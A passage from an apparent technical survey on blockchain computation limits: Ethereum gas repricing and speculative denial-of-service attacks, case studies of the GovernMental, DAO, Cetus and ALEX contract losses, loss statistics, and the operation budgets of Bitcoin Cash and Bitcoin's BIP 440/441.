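The formula at the start of this section applies to blocks, but some nodes also run transactions that never get into one. A block builder has to decide which transactions to include, and often the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Senders pay only for transactions that enter a block, so if the builder runs a transaction and then has to leave it out, the sender pays nothing.

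*Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks in Ethereum*, by Yaish, Qin and colleagues, describes three attacks that exploit this. The main one relies on sanctions. In August 2022, the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether came from, and some validators then refused to include transactions involving it. A transaction can reach a sanctioned address through a chain of contracts, so these validators have to run it to check whether it does.

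The attacker writes a contract that checks which validator is proposing the block. If that validator enforces the sanctions, the contract runs a long calculation and then pays a sanctioned address; otherwise it stops almost immediately. The enforcing validator runs the whole calculation and then has to discard the transaction. Another validator may include it, but the attacker then pays only for the short execution.

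A second attack fills the mempool, a node's list of transactions waiting to enter a block. The attacker sends chains of transactions that look valid until the first one runs and makes the rest invalid. Nodes drop honest users' transactions to make room for the attacker's. The third attack damages the reputation scores that block builders use to rank traders who submit bundles of transactions.

On a private test network, 140 transactions of the first kind were enough to stop a validator from including any transactions in its block. Yaish and colleagues put the expected cost of combining the first two attacks at $376. This cost falls as more validators enforce sanctions. An attacker due to propose the next block can exhaust its competitors almost for free by starting the block with a transaction that empties the account meant to pay for the others.

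The rest of the network can check an empty block quickly, so these attacks do not increase worst-case validation time. The victim loses fees, and users have to wait. Better prices wouldn't help, because the sender never pays them. A validator could stop running transactions in advance, but then it might include a forbidden payment. It could also run fewer of them, but it would lose some honest customers. Yaish and colleagues reported the attacks to the Ethereum Foundation and to Flashbots, a company whose software many validators use to obtain blocks, and both paid bounties.

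### New prices for larger blocks

*Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reports that developers meeting in Svalbard in spring 2026 agreed to raise the block gas limit again, from today's 60 million to at least 200 million after the Glamsterdam upgrade. If the slowest operation takes 20 nanoseconds per unit of gas, a block filled with that operation would take 4 seconds to run at the new limit, up from 1.2. To keep the worst case at 1.2 seconds, developers would have to get every operation down to 6 nanoseconds per unit or less, by making the software faster or charging more gas for slow operations.

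The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026), a June presentation, explains that underpriced operations prevent a higher gas limit, while overpriced ones waste capacity that nodes already have. Developers have therefore measured how fast the current software runs and are using the results to set new prices. In Glamsterdam, EIP-8038 raises the charges for accessing storage, and EIP-8037 raises those for new data. Developers last adjusted these prices in the Berlin upgrade.

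*EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists 18 proposals related to the repricing, but not all of them made it into the upgrade. The official list, *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), includes EIP-8037, EIP-8038 and the proposal to stop refunds from letting extra work into a block. It does not include EIP-7904, a general repricing of calculations that was still part of the plan in June.

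Another proposal missing from the list concerns zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof is a short piece of data that lets a node confirm the result of a block without running its transactions. Someone has to produce the proof first, which takes far more work than running the block. For that person's machine, the limit is

worst-case proving time ≤ block gas limit × highest ratio of proving time to gas charged

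An operation can be quick to run but slow to prove, and hashing is the usual example. Transactions in a block of 60 million gas can hash up to about 320 megabytes, which would take 0.64 seconds on an ordinary processor that hashes 500 megabytes a second. A prover must do much more work, because common hash functions consist of operations on individual bits, which are awkward to express in the arithmetic that these proofs use.

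*Glamsterdam Repricings* (Silva, 2025) lists EIP-7667, which would raise the price of hashing to reflect the work needed to prove it. Each operation has one price, whatever resources it uses, so a price high enough to protect provers would make everyone pay more for an operation that ordinary nodes handle easily. At the current price, an attacker can fill a block with hashes that use little gas but take a long time to prove.

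### The delay in autumn 2026

Ethereum Foundation developers replayed past transactions from the main network to see what the new gas prices would break. Most had the same outcome as before, according to *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026). Senders could avoid most of the problems by setting a higher gas limit, but some transactions failed even with a much higher one. The contracts behind those failures typically hard-code an amount of gas, such as the 2,300 that `transfer` forwards, or make decisions based on how much gas remains.

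Transactions signed in advance with a fixed gas limit can also fail. As with the pre-signed Bitcoin transactions in the dispute over confiscation, nobody can count them until their owners use them.

Glamsterdam took effect on the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026. It was due on Hoodi on 26 October, but the Foundation postponed that upgrade on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Delays Hoodi Upgrade as Review Covers 13 Contract Cases* (2026) describes how EIP-8037 could disrupt existing contracts. Some contracts track the gas they use, and under the new accounting their count can fall below zero, which makes the transaction fail. Others can underestimate the gas a call needs and provide too little.

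On 6 November, Marius van der Wijden wrote on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that ChainSecurity had found a few projects that would become vulnerable. Estimates of the number of affected contracts vary widely. CoinLab's *Glamsterdam could affect up to 15,000 Ethereum contracts* (2026) reports one developer's upper estimate of 10,000 to 15,000, which is weak evidence for how many will fail.

On 26 November the developers decided to go ahead without changing the protocol and set the December date for Hoodi, whose gas limit will rise to 200 million at the same time. The Foundation has contacted the teams whose contracts the new prices affect most and offers a website where anyone can check a contract's address.

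## Contracts frozen or robbed while every limit held

Gas limits and language restrictions protect the computers that run a contract, but do much less to protect the money it holds. In four well-known cases, people lost their money or could not withdraw it, even though nodes stayed within the limits and agreed on the result.

To sort out what went wrong in each case, it helps to ask whether the program ended, whether it used few resources, whether it had the authority to do what it did, and whether it did what its author meant. Metering the program and restricting the language mostly address only the first two questions.

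### A jackpot that took too much gas to pay

GovernMental was an openly advertised pyramid scheme that ran on Ethereum for about 40 days in early 2016. People lent it ether. Most of each new loan went to repay earlier lenders, and 5% went into a jackpot. If twelve hours passed without a new loan, the last lender won the jackpot and a new round began.

The contract kept one list of lenders' addresses and another of the amounts it owed them. RChain's *Out of gas when clearing arrays*, a bug report from another blockchain project, reproduces the two lines that emptied these lists at the end of a round:

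`creditorAddresses = new address[](0);`
`creditorAmounts = new uint[](0);`

Neither line contains a visible loop, but the compiled program has to reset every storage slot separately. At 5,000 gas per slot and two slots per lender, that takes 10,000 gas per lender. If a block allows 4 million gas, a round with more than 400 lenders can never finish. The refund for clearing storage doesn't help because it comes only after the program has finished running.

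GovernMental had so many lenders that every attempt to pay the winner ran out of gas, and nodes undid the whole transaction, including the payment. About 1,100 ether was stuck. The payout was otherwise correct, so a high enough block gas limit would have released it. The developer could have avoided the problem by keeping a count of current lenders, setting the count to zero, and letting the next round overwrite the old entries.

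*MadMax* (2018), a summary of research by Grech and colleagues on contracts that lock up this way, gives a more extreme example. A contract pays everyone on a list and keeps its place with an 8-bit counter, which can only count to 255. With 256 or more people on the list, the counter returns to 0 and the loop would never end, so the gas limit stops it, as intended, and nobody gets paid.

GovernMental also had a flaw that could have let its owner cheat the winner. In early 2016 a program could still reach Ethereum's limit of 1,024 nested calls. HackenProof describes how the owner could write a contract that calls itself until almost no levels are left and then calls GovernMental's payout function. The payment to the winner would need one more level, so it would fail. GovernMental did not check whether its payments succeeded, so it would start a new round and keep the money, which the owner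 could collect later.

Here the limit on nested calls works as specified, and the owner uses it to make somebody else's payment fail. Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SoK*, a survey of contract vulnerabilities, that filling all 1,024 levels takes about 40,000 gas. The rule that a call can pass on only 63/64 of its gas ended such attacks in October 2016.

### The DAO: withdrawing the same balance repeatedly

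The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract, raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Investors received tokens that let them vote on the fund's investments. To leave, an investor called the function `splitDAO`, which moved their share of the ether into a new fund.

*The DAO Incident* (2024) reproduces the end of `splitDAO`. The function first calls `withdrawRewardFor`, which pays out any reward the investor is due, and then sets the investor's balance to zero. If the investor is a contract, the payment runs its code, which can call `splitDAO` again before the balance is set to zero, a pattern called reentrancy.

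Suppose an attacker's tokens are worth 100 ether.

| What happens | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether moved out so far |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker calls `splitDAO`, which moves 100 ether to the new fund | 100 | 100 |
| `withdrawRewardFor` pays the attacker's contract, whose code calls `splitDAO` again | 100 | 200 |
| The second payment runs the same code, which calls `splitDAO` a third time | 100 | 300 |
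| The attacker's code stops calling, and the three calls finish, the last one first | 0 | 300 |

Each call is a legitimate withdrawal on its own. If the function had set the balance to zero before paying the reward, the second call would have withdrawn nothing. The attacker could also transfer the tokens to another account before the calls finished and use them again.

The attacker used this flaw on 17 June 2016. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) put the loss that day at more than 2 million ether, or $40 million. The final amount was 3.6 million ether, according to a lecture by Digital AI Finance. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) gives $150 million, but the fund had raised roughly that much in total.

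Gas measures computing work, and moving a million ether takes no more work than moving one, so gas did not stop the theft. The attacker paid for every nested call, but at 20 gwei per unit of gas, even a transaction that used 4 million gas would have cost only 0.08 ether. The gas limit restricted how many withdrawals fit into one transaction, but the attacker could send another.

A much tighter gas limit on a single call would have helped. The DAO paid rewards with a command that passes on nearly all the remaining gas. Solidity's `send` would have given the attacker's contract only 2,300 gas, too little to call `splitDAO` again. However, ChainSecurity found in 2019 that changing how much gas operations use can undo that protection.

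Experts already knew about reentrancy. Hacking Distributed, which had called for a moratorium on The DAO, notes that Least Authority's audit of Ethereum and a recent blog post by Peter Vessenes had both described it. It was still hard to avoid. A few weeks later, Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) examined a 31-line token contract that carefully checked its own records at the start of every function. An attacker could begin a withdrawal, which reduced the total in the contract's records, and then deposit the same ether again before the withdrawal finished. The contract then held more ether than its records showed, and the attacker could take the difference.

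The Ethereum community reversed the theft with a hard fork. Some people rejected the fork and kept the original chain running, so Ethereum split into two competing networks.

### Cetus: one wrong number in a safer language

Cetus is an exchange on the Sui blockchain, whose contracts are written in Move. Move was designed for handling assets, and its rules prevent a program from copying a coin or discarding one by accident. According to the auditing firm Cyfrin, a Move program also aborts when an ordinary calculation produces a number too large to store. In many older languages the number silently wraps around, as it did when somebody created 184 billion bitcoins in 2010.

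Move's overflow checks don't cover left shifts. Cetus used a left shift to multiply by 2<sup>64</sup> and relied on `checked_shlw`, a function in an open-source library, to make sure the result would fit.

The mistake can be shown with 8-bit numbers, the largest of which is 255. Suppose a program shifts a number left by 2 bits, which multiplies it by 4. The check should reject any number from 64 up, but it rejects only numbers above 192, so 65 passes. Multiplying 65 by 4 gives 260, which doesn't fit in 8 bits, so the machine keeps only the lowest 8 bits and the result is 4.

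Cetus's numbers had 256 bits, so the safe ones were those below 2<sup>192</sup>. The library's check instead rejected only numbers above

(2<sup>64</sup> − 1) × 2<sup>192</sup> = 2<sup>256</sup> − 2<sup>192</sup>

The check accepted all but about one in 2<sup>64</sup> of the possible numbers, when it should have accepted only one in 2<sup>64</sup>. It handled small numbers correctly, so ordinary trades would not have revealed the error.

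The contract used the faulty result to calculate how many tokens somebody must deposit for a given share of a trading pool. On 22 May 2025, an attacker asked for an enormous share. The number wrapped around, so the required deposit was tiny, but the pool still recorded the full share. The attacker then withdrew it at full value.

The attacker first borrowed tokens through a flash swap, which lets anyone borrow from a pool if they repay within the same transaction. In one round that ChainCatcher traces, the attacker twice withdrew about 10 million haSUI (a token that represents SUI, Sui's currency), and kept about 10 million haSUI and 5.8 million SUI after repaying the loan. The attacker repeated this across about 46 trading pairs, according to LancerShield.

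BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) puts the loss at about $223 million, the largest theft of 2025 from a decentralized finance (DeFi) project, which offers financial services through contracts. Cetus's incident report, summarized in The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, gives the same amount and cause. Sui's validators froze about $162 million of the stolen funds, but the attacker had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum.

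The repair replaced the wrong threshold with 2<sup>192</sup> and changed "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". Move's protection covered nearly all arithmetic, but the loss came through a shift, the only operation in this calculation that Move left the programmer to check. If Cetus's programmers had written an ordinary multiplication instead, Move would have aborted the transaction.

### ALEX: a theft in a language without reentrancy

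Stacks, a smart-contract network tied to Bitcoin, uses a language called Clarity that its designers deliberately made less powerful than Ethereum's. Clarity has no recursion and no open-ended loops. A program can repeat a step only for each item in a list, and every list has a fixed maximum length, so anyone can calculate the maximum number of steps in advance. A contract can't call back into another that is still running, which rules out the kind of attack used on The DAO. Arithmetic that overflows fails. The network stores and runs the source code as its author wrote it, so people can read exactly what a contract does.

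ALEX, an exchange on Stacks, let anyone list a new token. Since a token is a contract, a stranger's code could run inside ALEX's trades. ALEX therefore required proof that the token's code matched an approved template. ALEX's *Analysis of June X Security Incident* (2025) describes the sequence an attacker used to get around this check in June 2025.

| Block | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 1,508,036 | Tried to deploy a harmless contract that matched the template but depended on a token that didn't exist yet. The deployment failed, but the transaction was still in the block. |
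| 1,508,036 | Deployed a malicious contract under the same name. |
| 1,508,037 | Deployed the missing token. |
| 1,508,061 | Asked ALEX to list the contract, with the failed deployment as proof. |
| 1,508,068 | Withdrew other people's tokens from ALEX's pools. |

ALEX's check confirmed that a block contained a transaction with the right code, but not that the deployment had succeeded or that the contract now using that name had the same code.

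ALEX blamed Clarity, saying the language could not reliably detect failed transactions. The Stacks Foundation's *Statement Regarding ALEX Incident on June 6th, 2025* (2025) rejected this. The function ALEX used, `was-tx-mined-compact`, reports only whether a transaction is in a block, but ALEX took that as proof that the transaction had succeeded. Other exchanges on Stacks had avoided this mistake. The Foundation has an interest in defending its network, but its point about the function is convincing.

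rekt.news' *AlexLab* locates the flaw elsewhere, in the vault that held the tokens of all ALEX's pools. To carry out a trade, the vault called the new token's transfer function using `as-contract`, a Clarity feature that makes the calling contract count as the sender of whatever happens next. The malicious transfer function therefore ran with the vault's authority. It could order other tokens out of the vault, and as far as their contracts could determine, the order came from their owner. The attacker never had to call back into the vault, so the ban on reentrancy made no difference. The security firm Halborn also blames the vault's access controls.

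rekt.news goes further and writes that failed transactions had nothing to do with the theft. That seems too strong, given how specific ALEX's sequence is. The two explanations fit together: the faulty proof got the malicious token onto the exchange, and `as-contract` let it empty the vault. A correct check at either point would probably have prevented the theft.

The size of the loss is also disputed. ALEX reported $8,373,227 and promised to reimburse its users in full. rekt.news added up the transfers on the blockchain and got $16.18 million. Most of the gap seems to come from two tokens, aBTC and ALEX's own, which make up $7.55 million of the larger total and don't appear among the assets in ALEX's count. Without them, the two figures differ by less than $300,000.

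ALEX had paid for audits. By its own account, the firm CoinFabrik reviewed the listing feature in February 2025 and found no serious problems. rekt.news mentions two later audits, but they covered a trading system that ALEX had not yet launched, not the vault.

Clarity has since gained features that address both flaws. *Clarity 4 Proposal* describes a function that returns the hash of another contract's code, so that an exchange can check the code itself instead of a record of its deployment. obycode, in *[Clarity-4] restrict-assets?*, explains that a second function, `restrict-assets?`, forbids any assets from leaving an account while a piece of code runs, except those the programmer explicitly allows. When the code finishes, the virtual machine checks what left the account and returns an error if any allowance was exceeded.

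ChainCatcher's *Stacks network activates Clarity 4 smart contract language* (2025) reported that the new version of the language took effect in November 2025. Stacks' *SIP-033 Update* (2025) calls both functions especially important for ALEX, though it links them to ALEX's planned trading system and does not mention the theft. `restrict-assets?` works much like a gas limit, except that it counts assets instead of computing work. If ALEX's vault had used it to allow only the token being traded, the malicious transfer could not have taken the others. Programmers still have to remember to use the function and choose the right allowances.

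### Four questions about the four cases

| | Did the program end? | Was it cheap to run? | Did it have the authority? | Did it do what its author meant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovernMental | Yes, when the gas ran out | No | Yes, over its own lists and money | It would have, with enough gas |
| The DAO | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the fund's ether | No |
| Cetus | Yes | Yes | Yes, anyone could add and withdraw liquidity | No |
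| ALEX | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the vault lent its own | No |

All four programs halted. Only GovernMental needed more gas than its network allowed, and in that case the limit itself caused the harm. The other three stayed within their networks' limits but did something their programmers did not intend.

The answers about authority are all "yes" because only a contract's code defines who may do what. When the code is wrong, it grants the wrong permissions. A separate limit on authority could easily have made a difference only in ALEX's case, since there was no reason for the vault to let a new token move all the others.

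A language without loops, in which lists have a maximum length, would have prevented the GovernMental problem, because the contract would have had to turn away new lenders once the list was full. Such a language would not have saved The DAO, where the repetition came from calls between contracts, or changed the arithmetic at Cetus. ALEX already used such a language and was still robbed.

A ban on calls to other contracts would have prevented the attacks on The DAO and ALEX. But it would also have ruled out ALEX in its actual form, because an exchange has to call the contracts of the tokens it trades. Clarity's narrower rule, which forbids only calls back into a running contract, would have stopped the attack on The DAO and still allowed exchanges. The error at Cetus was inside a single calculation, so the ban would not have removed it, though it might have made it harder to borrow the money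 used to start the attack.

A language without stored state would have prevented all four losses, because none of the four contracts could have been written in it. A fund has to record who invested, and an exchange has to record who owns which share of a pool. Bitcoin Script avoids these losses mainly by not supporting such services. Even so, its OP_RETURN flaw of 2010 let anyone spend other people's coins.

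### The case for a smaller language

The Continuations blog post *On-Chain versus Off-Chain Computation, Turing Completeness and Zero Knowledge Proofs* argues that Ethereum's supporters paid too much attention to whether programs stop. It considers it more important to know whether a new contract will make an existing one misbehave, which gas limits don't help determine. In a Turing-complete language, the post argues, the only general way to find out is to run everything. It recommends writing contracts in a restricted language, doing longer calculations off the blockchain, and confirming the results on the blockchain with zero-knowledge proofs. People could then work out in advance how a new contract would affect the whole system.

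Restricting what programmers can write does remove whole classes of error. Rezaei and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and collected 29 kinds of contract vulnerability, five of which they consider obsolete. Changes to Solidity or Ethereum eliminated four of the five. One came from Solidity making functions public by default, which exposed functions that should have been private and gave attackers a way to steal money. Since 2018 the compiler has rejected any function that doesn't explicitly state its visibility.

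New opcodes can also create vulnerabilities, because developers can misuse them. SIR Trading lost $355,000 in March 2025 through its use of transient storage, which Ethereum had added a year earlier.

This argument is weak where it assumes that people will work out what they could work out. Somebody has to think of the right question before any analysis can answer it. ALEX's contracts were in a language designed for analysis, and auditors had examined the listing feature, but apparently nobody asked whether a failed deployment would pass the check. A smaller language makes it easier to prove that a contract has a given property, but no easier to decide which properties matter.

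### Counting the losses

The opposing view is that most large losses come from logic that any useful language can express. Euler Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, lost $197 million in four minutes in March 2023. The attacker combined a function that lacked a safety check, a discount for people who take over bad debts, and a flash loan, which works like a flash swap. Rezaei and colleagues found no overflow or reentrancy in the code. They concluded that it did what its designers intended and that the vulnerability lay in the design.

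Rezaei and colleagues studied 50 large attacks on Ethereum and related networks between 2022 and early 2025. They traced 14 to coding errors, 12 to unsound economic design, 12 to mistakes in running the project, such as a faulty upgrade or a former developer who still had access, and 12 to trusting outside data or other contracts too much. Only 19 of the 50 involved only a defect in the code.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) has a broader scope, covering 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of $7.76 billion. The table compares the two counts where their categories match.

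| Cause | Beyer: incidents | Beyer: losses | Rezaei and colleagues: losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | $1,894 million (24.4%) | |
| Phishing and other deception | 12 | $1,511 million (19.5%) | |
| Access control | 30 | $994 million (12.8%) | $418 million |
| Price manipulation | 43 | $666 million (8.6%) | $280 million |
| Bridges between blockchains | 4 | $593 million (7.6%) | |
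| Forged or reused signatures | 2 | $516 million (6.6%) | |
| Faulty business logic | 37 | $298 million (3.8%) | $177 million |
| Overflow and other arithmetic | 7 | $288 million (3.7%) | $49 million |
| Flash loans | 5 | $266 million (3.4%) | |
| Reentrancy | 14 | $256 million (3.3%) | $119 million |
| Compromised suppliers | 7 | $243 million (3.1%) | |
| Manipulated votes | 5 | $206 million (2.7%) | $5 million |

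Reentrancy and arithmetic errors are the ones a stricter language can most clearly prevent. They caused $544 million, or 7%, of the losses Beyer counted. But about half the total came from stolen keys, deceived employees, compromised suppliers and manipulated votes, which Beyer classes as attacks outside the contract's code. A restricted language isn't meant to prevent such attacks, so it seems fairer to exclude them. Reentrancy and arithmetic errors then account for 14% of the losses and 14% of the incidents. In Rezaei and colleagues' sample, which excludes thefts that needed no flaw in a contract, reentrancy and integer underflow come to 12%.

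Even 14% may overstate the share of losses that stricter languages could prevent. Cetus accounts for $223 million of the $288 million in arithmetic losses, and its language already checked for ordinary overflow. But a language with good asset controls, such as Clarity's new function, might prevent some of the losses listed under access control.

The figures also make the categories look more reliable than they are. Beyer lists the Euler theft as a flash-loan attack, while Rezaei and colleagues put it under both access control and business logic. The $197 million stolen is more than their total for business logic, so they must have counted at least part of it elsewhere. Their list of 50 attacks also appears to include the July 2024 LI.FI theft twice. In the $181 million attack on Beanstalk, somebody passed a proposal with borrowed votes. Beyer treats this attack as lying outside the code,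 although a different voting rule in the contract could have stopped it.

Eight thefts make up half of Beyer's total, and the phishing attack on the exchange Bybit in February 2025 alone makes up 18%. The finding that language-level errors cause a minority of losses doesn't depend on any one of these cases, but the exact ranking does.

*Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) examines attacks that distort a contract's economic calculations, and finds that a false price often results from an earlier error. In real attacks, the most common errors were trusting a price from the wrong source and failing to protect a trading pool's records. Auditors more often found mistakes in a project's internal accounting. A program written in a language without loops can still contain any of these errors, since each may need only a few lines of ordinary arithmetic.

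Reentrancy has become less important even on Ethereum, which never banned it. The security firm Zealynx notes that it fell from second to eighth place in the 2026 edition of a widely used list of contract risks. Nearly all projects now use a standard guard that blocks repeated calls, and automated tools catch the classic form of the mistake. Programmers now get much of the protection that Clarity builds in, but only when they remember to use the guard.

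Counts like these can't show how much money Clarity has saved. Ethereum and BNB Chain, a network that runs the same kind of contracts, account for 199 of Beyer's 218 incidents. Beyer points out that other networks may be safer, or may hold too little money to attract skilled attackers. CertiK's *Clarity* puts the money in Stacks contracts at about $80 million in August 2024. The lending service Zest Protocol, one of these contracts, had lost about $1 million that April through a flaw in its borrowing function. A fair comparison would need the losses per dollar at risk for contracts that offer similar services, which neither count provides.

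## Putting a computing budget into a restricted language

Tapscript has a budget for signature checks, but Bitcoin still limits everything else with caps, such as 520 bytes for a stack item. These caps restrict people who want longer calculations, so developers of Script and similar languages have begun counting other operations against a budget too. This lets them relax the caps and, on one network, allow loops.

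### Bitcoin Cash replaces a cap with a budget

Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in 2017 and kept Script, including the cap of 201 operations. Dreyzehner (2021), in *Targeted Virtual Machine Limits*, argues that the cap made contracts more expensive to develop. Developers had to leave out features or spread a contract over several inputs, which made the contract harder to audit.

After more than three years of revisions, the proposal took effect in May 2025. It removed the cap on operations, raised the limit on stack items from 520 to 10,000 bytes, and gave each input a budget of

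800 × (41 + length of the unlocking script in bytes)

An input takes up at least 41 bytes besides its unlocking script, so the budget is roughly proportional to the space the input uses. These are the main charges:

| What the node does | Charge |
|---|---|
| Processes any instruction, even in a branch it skips | 100 |
| Pushes an item onto the stack | the item's length in bytes |
| Moves an item to the top with OP_ROLL | the item's depth in the stack |
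| Adds or subtracts | the length of the result |
| Multiplies or divides | the length of the result, plus the product of the two input lengths |
| Hashes data | 64 for each 64-byte block |
| Checks a signature | 26,000 |

The charges for an operation are added together. For example, an addition with a 5-byte result uses 100 units of the budget for the instruction, 5 for pushing the result and 5 for the arithmetic, or 110 in total.

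An unlocking script of 100 bytes has room for about one signature and one public key. Its budget is 800 × 141 = 112,800, enough for at most 1,128 instructions at the base charge of 100. The seven-step payment to Bob would use about 27,000, nearly all of it for the signature check.

Hashing has a separate limit of 3.5 blocks per byte, which allows the same input 493 blocks, or about 31 kilobytes of data. Nodes relay a transaction only if it uses at most a seventh of that limit.

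Dreyzehner derived the numbers from what the old rules already allowed, so that the slowest possible transaction would not become slower. The old cap reset the operation count between the unlocking script and the locking script, and the budget closes this loophole by covering both with a single total.

The cap on item size can still stop a script before its budget runs out. Bitcoin Cash has OP_CAT, so a script can keep doubling an item. Starting from one byte, 13 doublings produce 8,192 bytes and use about 27,000 units. The 14th fails because the item would exceed 10,000 bytes, although three quarters of the budget is left.

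### Loops that end because the budget does

Once a budget covered every instruction, Bitcoin Cash could add loops. *2026-05-15 Network Upgrade Specification* (imaginary_username, 2026) lists them among four changes for 15 May 2026, along with functions that a script can define and call.

The design in *Bounded Looping Operations* (Dreyzehner, 2021) comes from the programming language Forth and needs two opcodes. At OP_BEGIN, the node records its position in the script. OP_UNTIL removes the top item from the stack. If that item is zero, the node goes back to the instruction after OP_BEGIN. Otherwise, it carries on.

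One of Dreyzehner's examples adds up the amounts of all the coins a transaction spends. Without loops, a programmer has to choose a maximum number of coins and write out the addition for each one, which takes 51 instructions for up to four coins. A loop handles any number of coins in 14 instructions. Each pass through the loop runs ten instructions and uses a little over 1,000 units, so a budget of 112,800 units covers about a hundred coins.

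It is just as easy to write a loop that never ends on its own:

`OP_BEGIN OP_0 OP_UNTIL`

OP_0 pushes a zero, OP_UNTIL removes it, and the node goes back to OP_0. Each pass through this loop uses 200 units, so a budget of 112,800 units runs out after at most 563 passes, which makes the transaction invalid.

Until May 2026, Bitcoin Cash scripts clearly had to terminate because the language had no way to jump backwards. Now they terminate because every instruction uses at least 100 units of a finite budget. Genet and colleagues' proof for Ethereum uses a similar argument.

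The length of the unlocking script determines the budget, so a node can still use it to calculate a limit on running time. But the limit now also depends on a number that developers can change. A June 2025 version of the loops proposal lowered the charge of 100 per instruction, which would have allowed more iterations for the same budget, and the next version restored it in September. The original 2021 proposal had a separate counter for repeated bytes. Dreyzehner removed it in December 2024, when the general budget was about to make it unnecessary.

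Dreyzehner considered a more flexible opcode, OP_GOTO, that could jump anywhere in a script. It would have shortened some contracts but made scripts harder to understand. With OP_BEGIN and OP_UNTIL, a reader can at least see where each loop starts and ends.

### Charging Bitcoin's old opcodes by the byte

Removing the cap and adding loops both required hard forks. Bitcoin's developers avoid hard forks, so a similar plan for Bitcoin has to work as a soft fork.

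Rusty Russell, a Bitcoin developer, circulated four draft proposals in autumn 2025 that Bitcoin Optech (2025) describes as restoring Script's capabilities. Two of them received BIP numbers in March 2026. BIP 440, *Varops Budget For Script Runtime Constraint* (Russell and Moik, 2026), defines a computing budget. BIP 441 uses that budget to bring back the 15 opcodes that Nakamoto disabled in 2010.

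The new rules would apply only to tapscripts marked with the version number 0xC2, so existing coins would keep their present rules. Today's nodes accept any spend through a script with that number without checking the script, so a soft fork can give the number a meaning, as it can with an unused OP_SUCCESS opcode.

The budget belongs to the transaction as a whole:

budget = 10,000 × transaction weight

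A byte of unlocking data has a weight of 1, and any other byte has a weight of 4. Russell and Moik chose one budget for the whole transaction instead of one for each input because a script in a small input may need to examine data from a larger input.

"Varops" refers to operations on variable-length data. Once stack items can be large, most of the work is reading and writing their bytes, so the charges are based on the bytes read and written.

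| What the node does | Charge |
|---|---|
| Compares items, or checks whether one is zero | 2 per byte |
| Copies data, as OP_DUP and OP_CAT do | 3 per byte |
| Adds two numbers | 9 per byte of the longer one |
| Hashes data | 50 per byte |
| Moves an item to the top with OP_ROLL | 48 for each place in the stack |
| Multiplies numbers of a and b bytes | 3(a + b) + 27ab/8 |
| Checks a signature | 500,000 |

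For arithmetic, the node first rounds lengths up to a multiple of 8 bytes, because processors handle 8 bytes at a time. Multiplying two 1,000-byte numbers uses 3,381,000 units, so a transaction of weight 1,000, with a budget of 10 million, could do it twice. The number of units grows with the product of the lengths, so the node has to check the budget before it starts multiplying.

The charge depends on how many bytes a number occupies, not on its value. Adding 1 to 0 normally incurs a small charge, but Russell, writing as rustyrussell (2026), told the reviewer Murch in *BIP440* that somebody could store the 0 as two megabytes of zeros. The addition would then be charged 18 million units. Murch had found it confusing that the draft described every opcode byte by byte instead of saying that it adds or multiplies two numbers. Russell answered that the charges are only right if the description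 includes every step that takes time.

Unlike Bitcoin Cash, BIP 440 doesn't charge for the instruction itself, so dropping an item from the stack, for instance, is free. Russell and Moik can omit this charge because their language still has no loops, so a block can't run more instructions than it has bytes. Termination therefore still follows from the syntax, and the budget limits only how long each step takes. If somebody added OP_BEGIN and OP_UNTIL to this version of Script without changing the charges, a loop of free instructions could run forever.

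### The doubling script with a budget

BIP 441 would raise the maximum size of a stack item from 520 bytes to 4,000,000, enough to hold a whole transaction. Together, the items could take up 8,000,000 bytes, up from about 500,000 today, and the maximum number of items would rise from 1,000 to 32,768.

Suppose a script in a transaction of weight 1,000 starts with one byte and repeats OP_DUP and OP_CAT. In the first doubling, OP_DUP copies 1 byte for 3 units and OP_CAT writes 2 bytes for 6, so the pair costs 9. The next pair costs 18, and the one after that 36. After k doublings, the total is

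9 × (2<sup>k</sup> − 1)

| Doublings | Length of the item | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 bytes | 9,207 |
| 19 | 524,288 bytes | 4,718,583 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 bytes | 9,437,175 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 bytes | 18,874,359 |

The transaction has 10 million units, enough for at most 20 doublings. After the 20th, 562,825 units remain, and the next OP_DUP alone would use over 3 million.

Even the 20th doubling is useful only if the script then removes the result. At the end of a script, the node checks that the remaining item is not zero, and Russell and Moik count 2 units per byte for that check, or about 2.1 million for a one-megabyte item. A script that leaves the doubled item on the stack therefore has to stop at 19 doublings.

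The 40-doubling script usually given as the reason for OP_CAT's removal would use about 9.9 trillion units, while a full block has 40 billion. The cap on item size would stop the script at the 22nd doubling anyway, however large the transaction.

### Setting the budget

Russell and Moik wanted the slowest block under the new rules to take no longer than the slowest block today. They started from signatures, because a block can already contain 80,000 signature checks. At 500,000 units per check, a full block's budget is 40 billion units. Every other operation then had to be at least as fast per unit as a signature check.

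Benchmark scripts repeated each opcode until they filled the block or used up the budget, with items of many sizes, and were timed on 14 machines, including a Raspberry Pi 5 and several desktop computers. On every machine, the slowest of these blocks was faster than the slowest block that today's rules allow. Checking signatures and hashing 520-byte items were often still the slowest operations in a block. The new opcodes were nearly as slow in a few cases, such as multiplying one-byte numbers or copying items of up to two megabytes.

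The tests compare each machine only with itself. A machine that takes a long time to check today's slowest block could take about as long with the new rules, and the 14 results would still count as a success.

An earlier set of charges did less well. *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget (Great Script Restoration)*, a forum thread that Moik started in November 2025, used a budget of 5,200 units per unit of weight and charged 10 units per byte for hashing, so each byte of script provided enough budget to hash a 520-byte item. But a developer who ran the tests calculated that the charge for SHA-256 should be nearly 15 units per byte on their own machine, plus a fixed amount for each hash.

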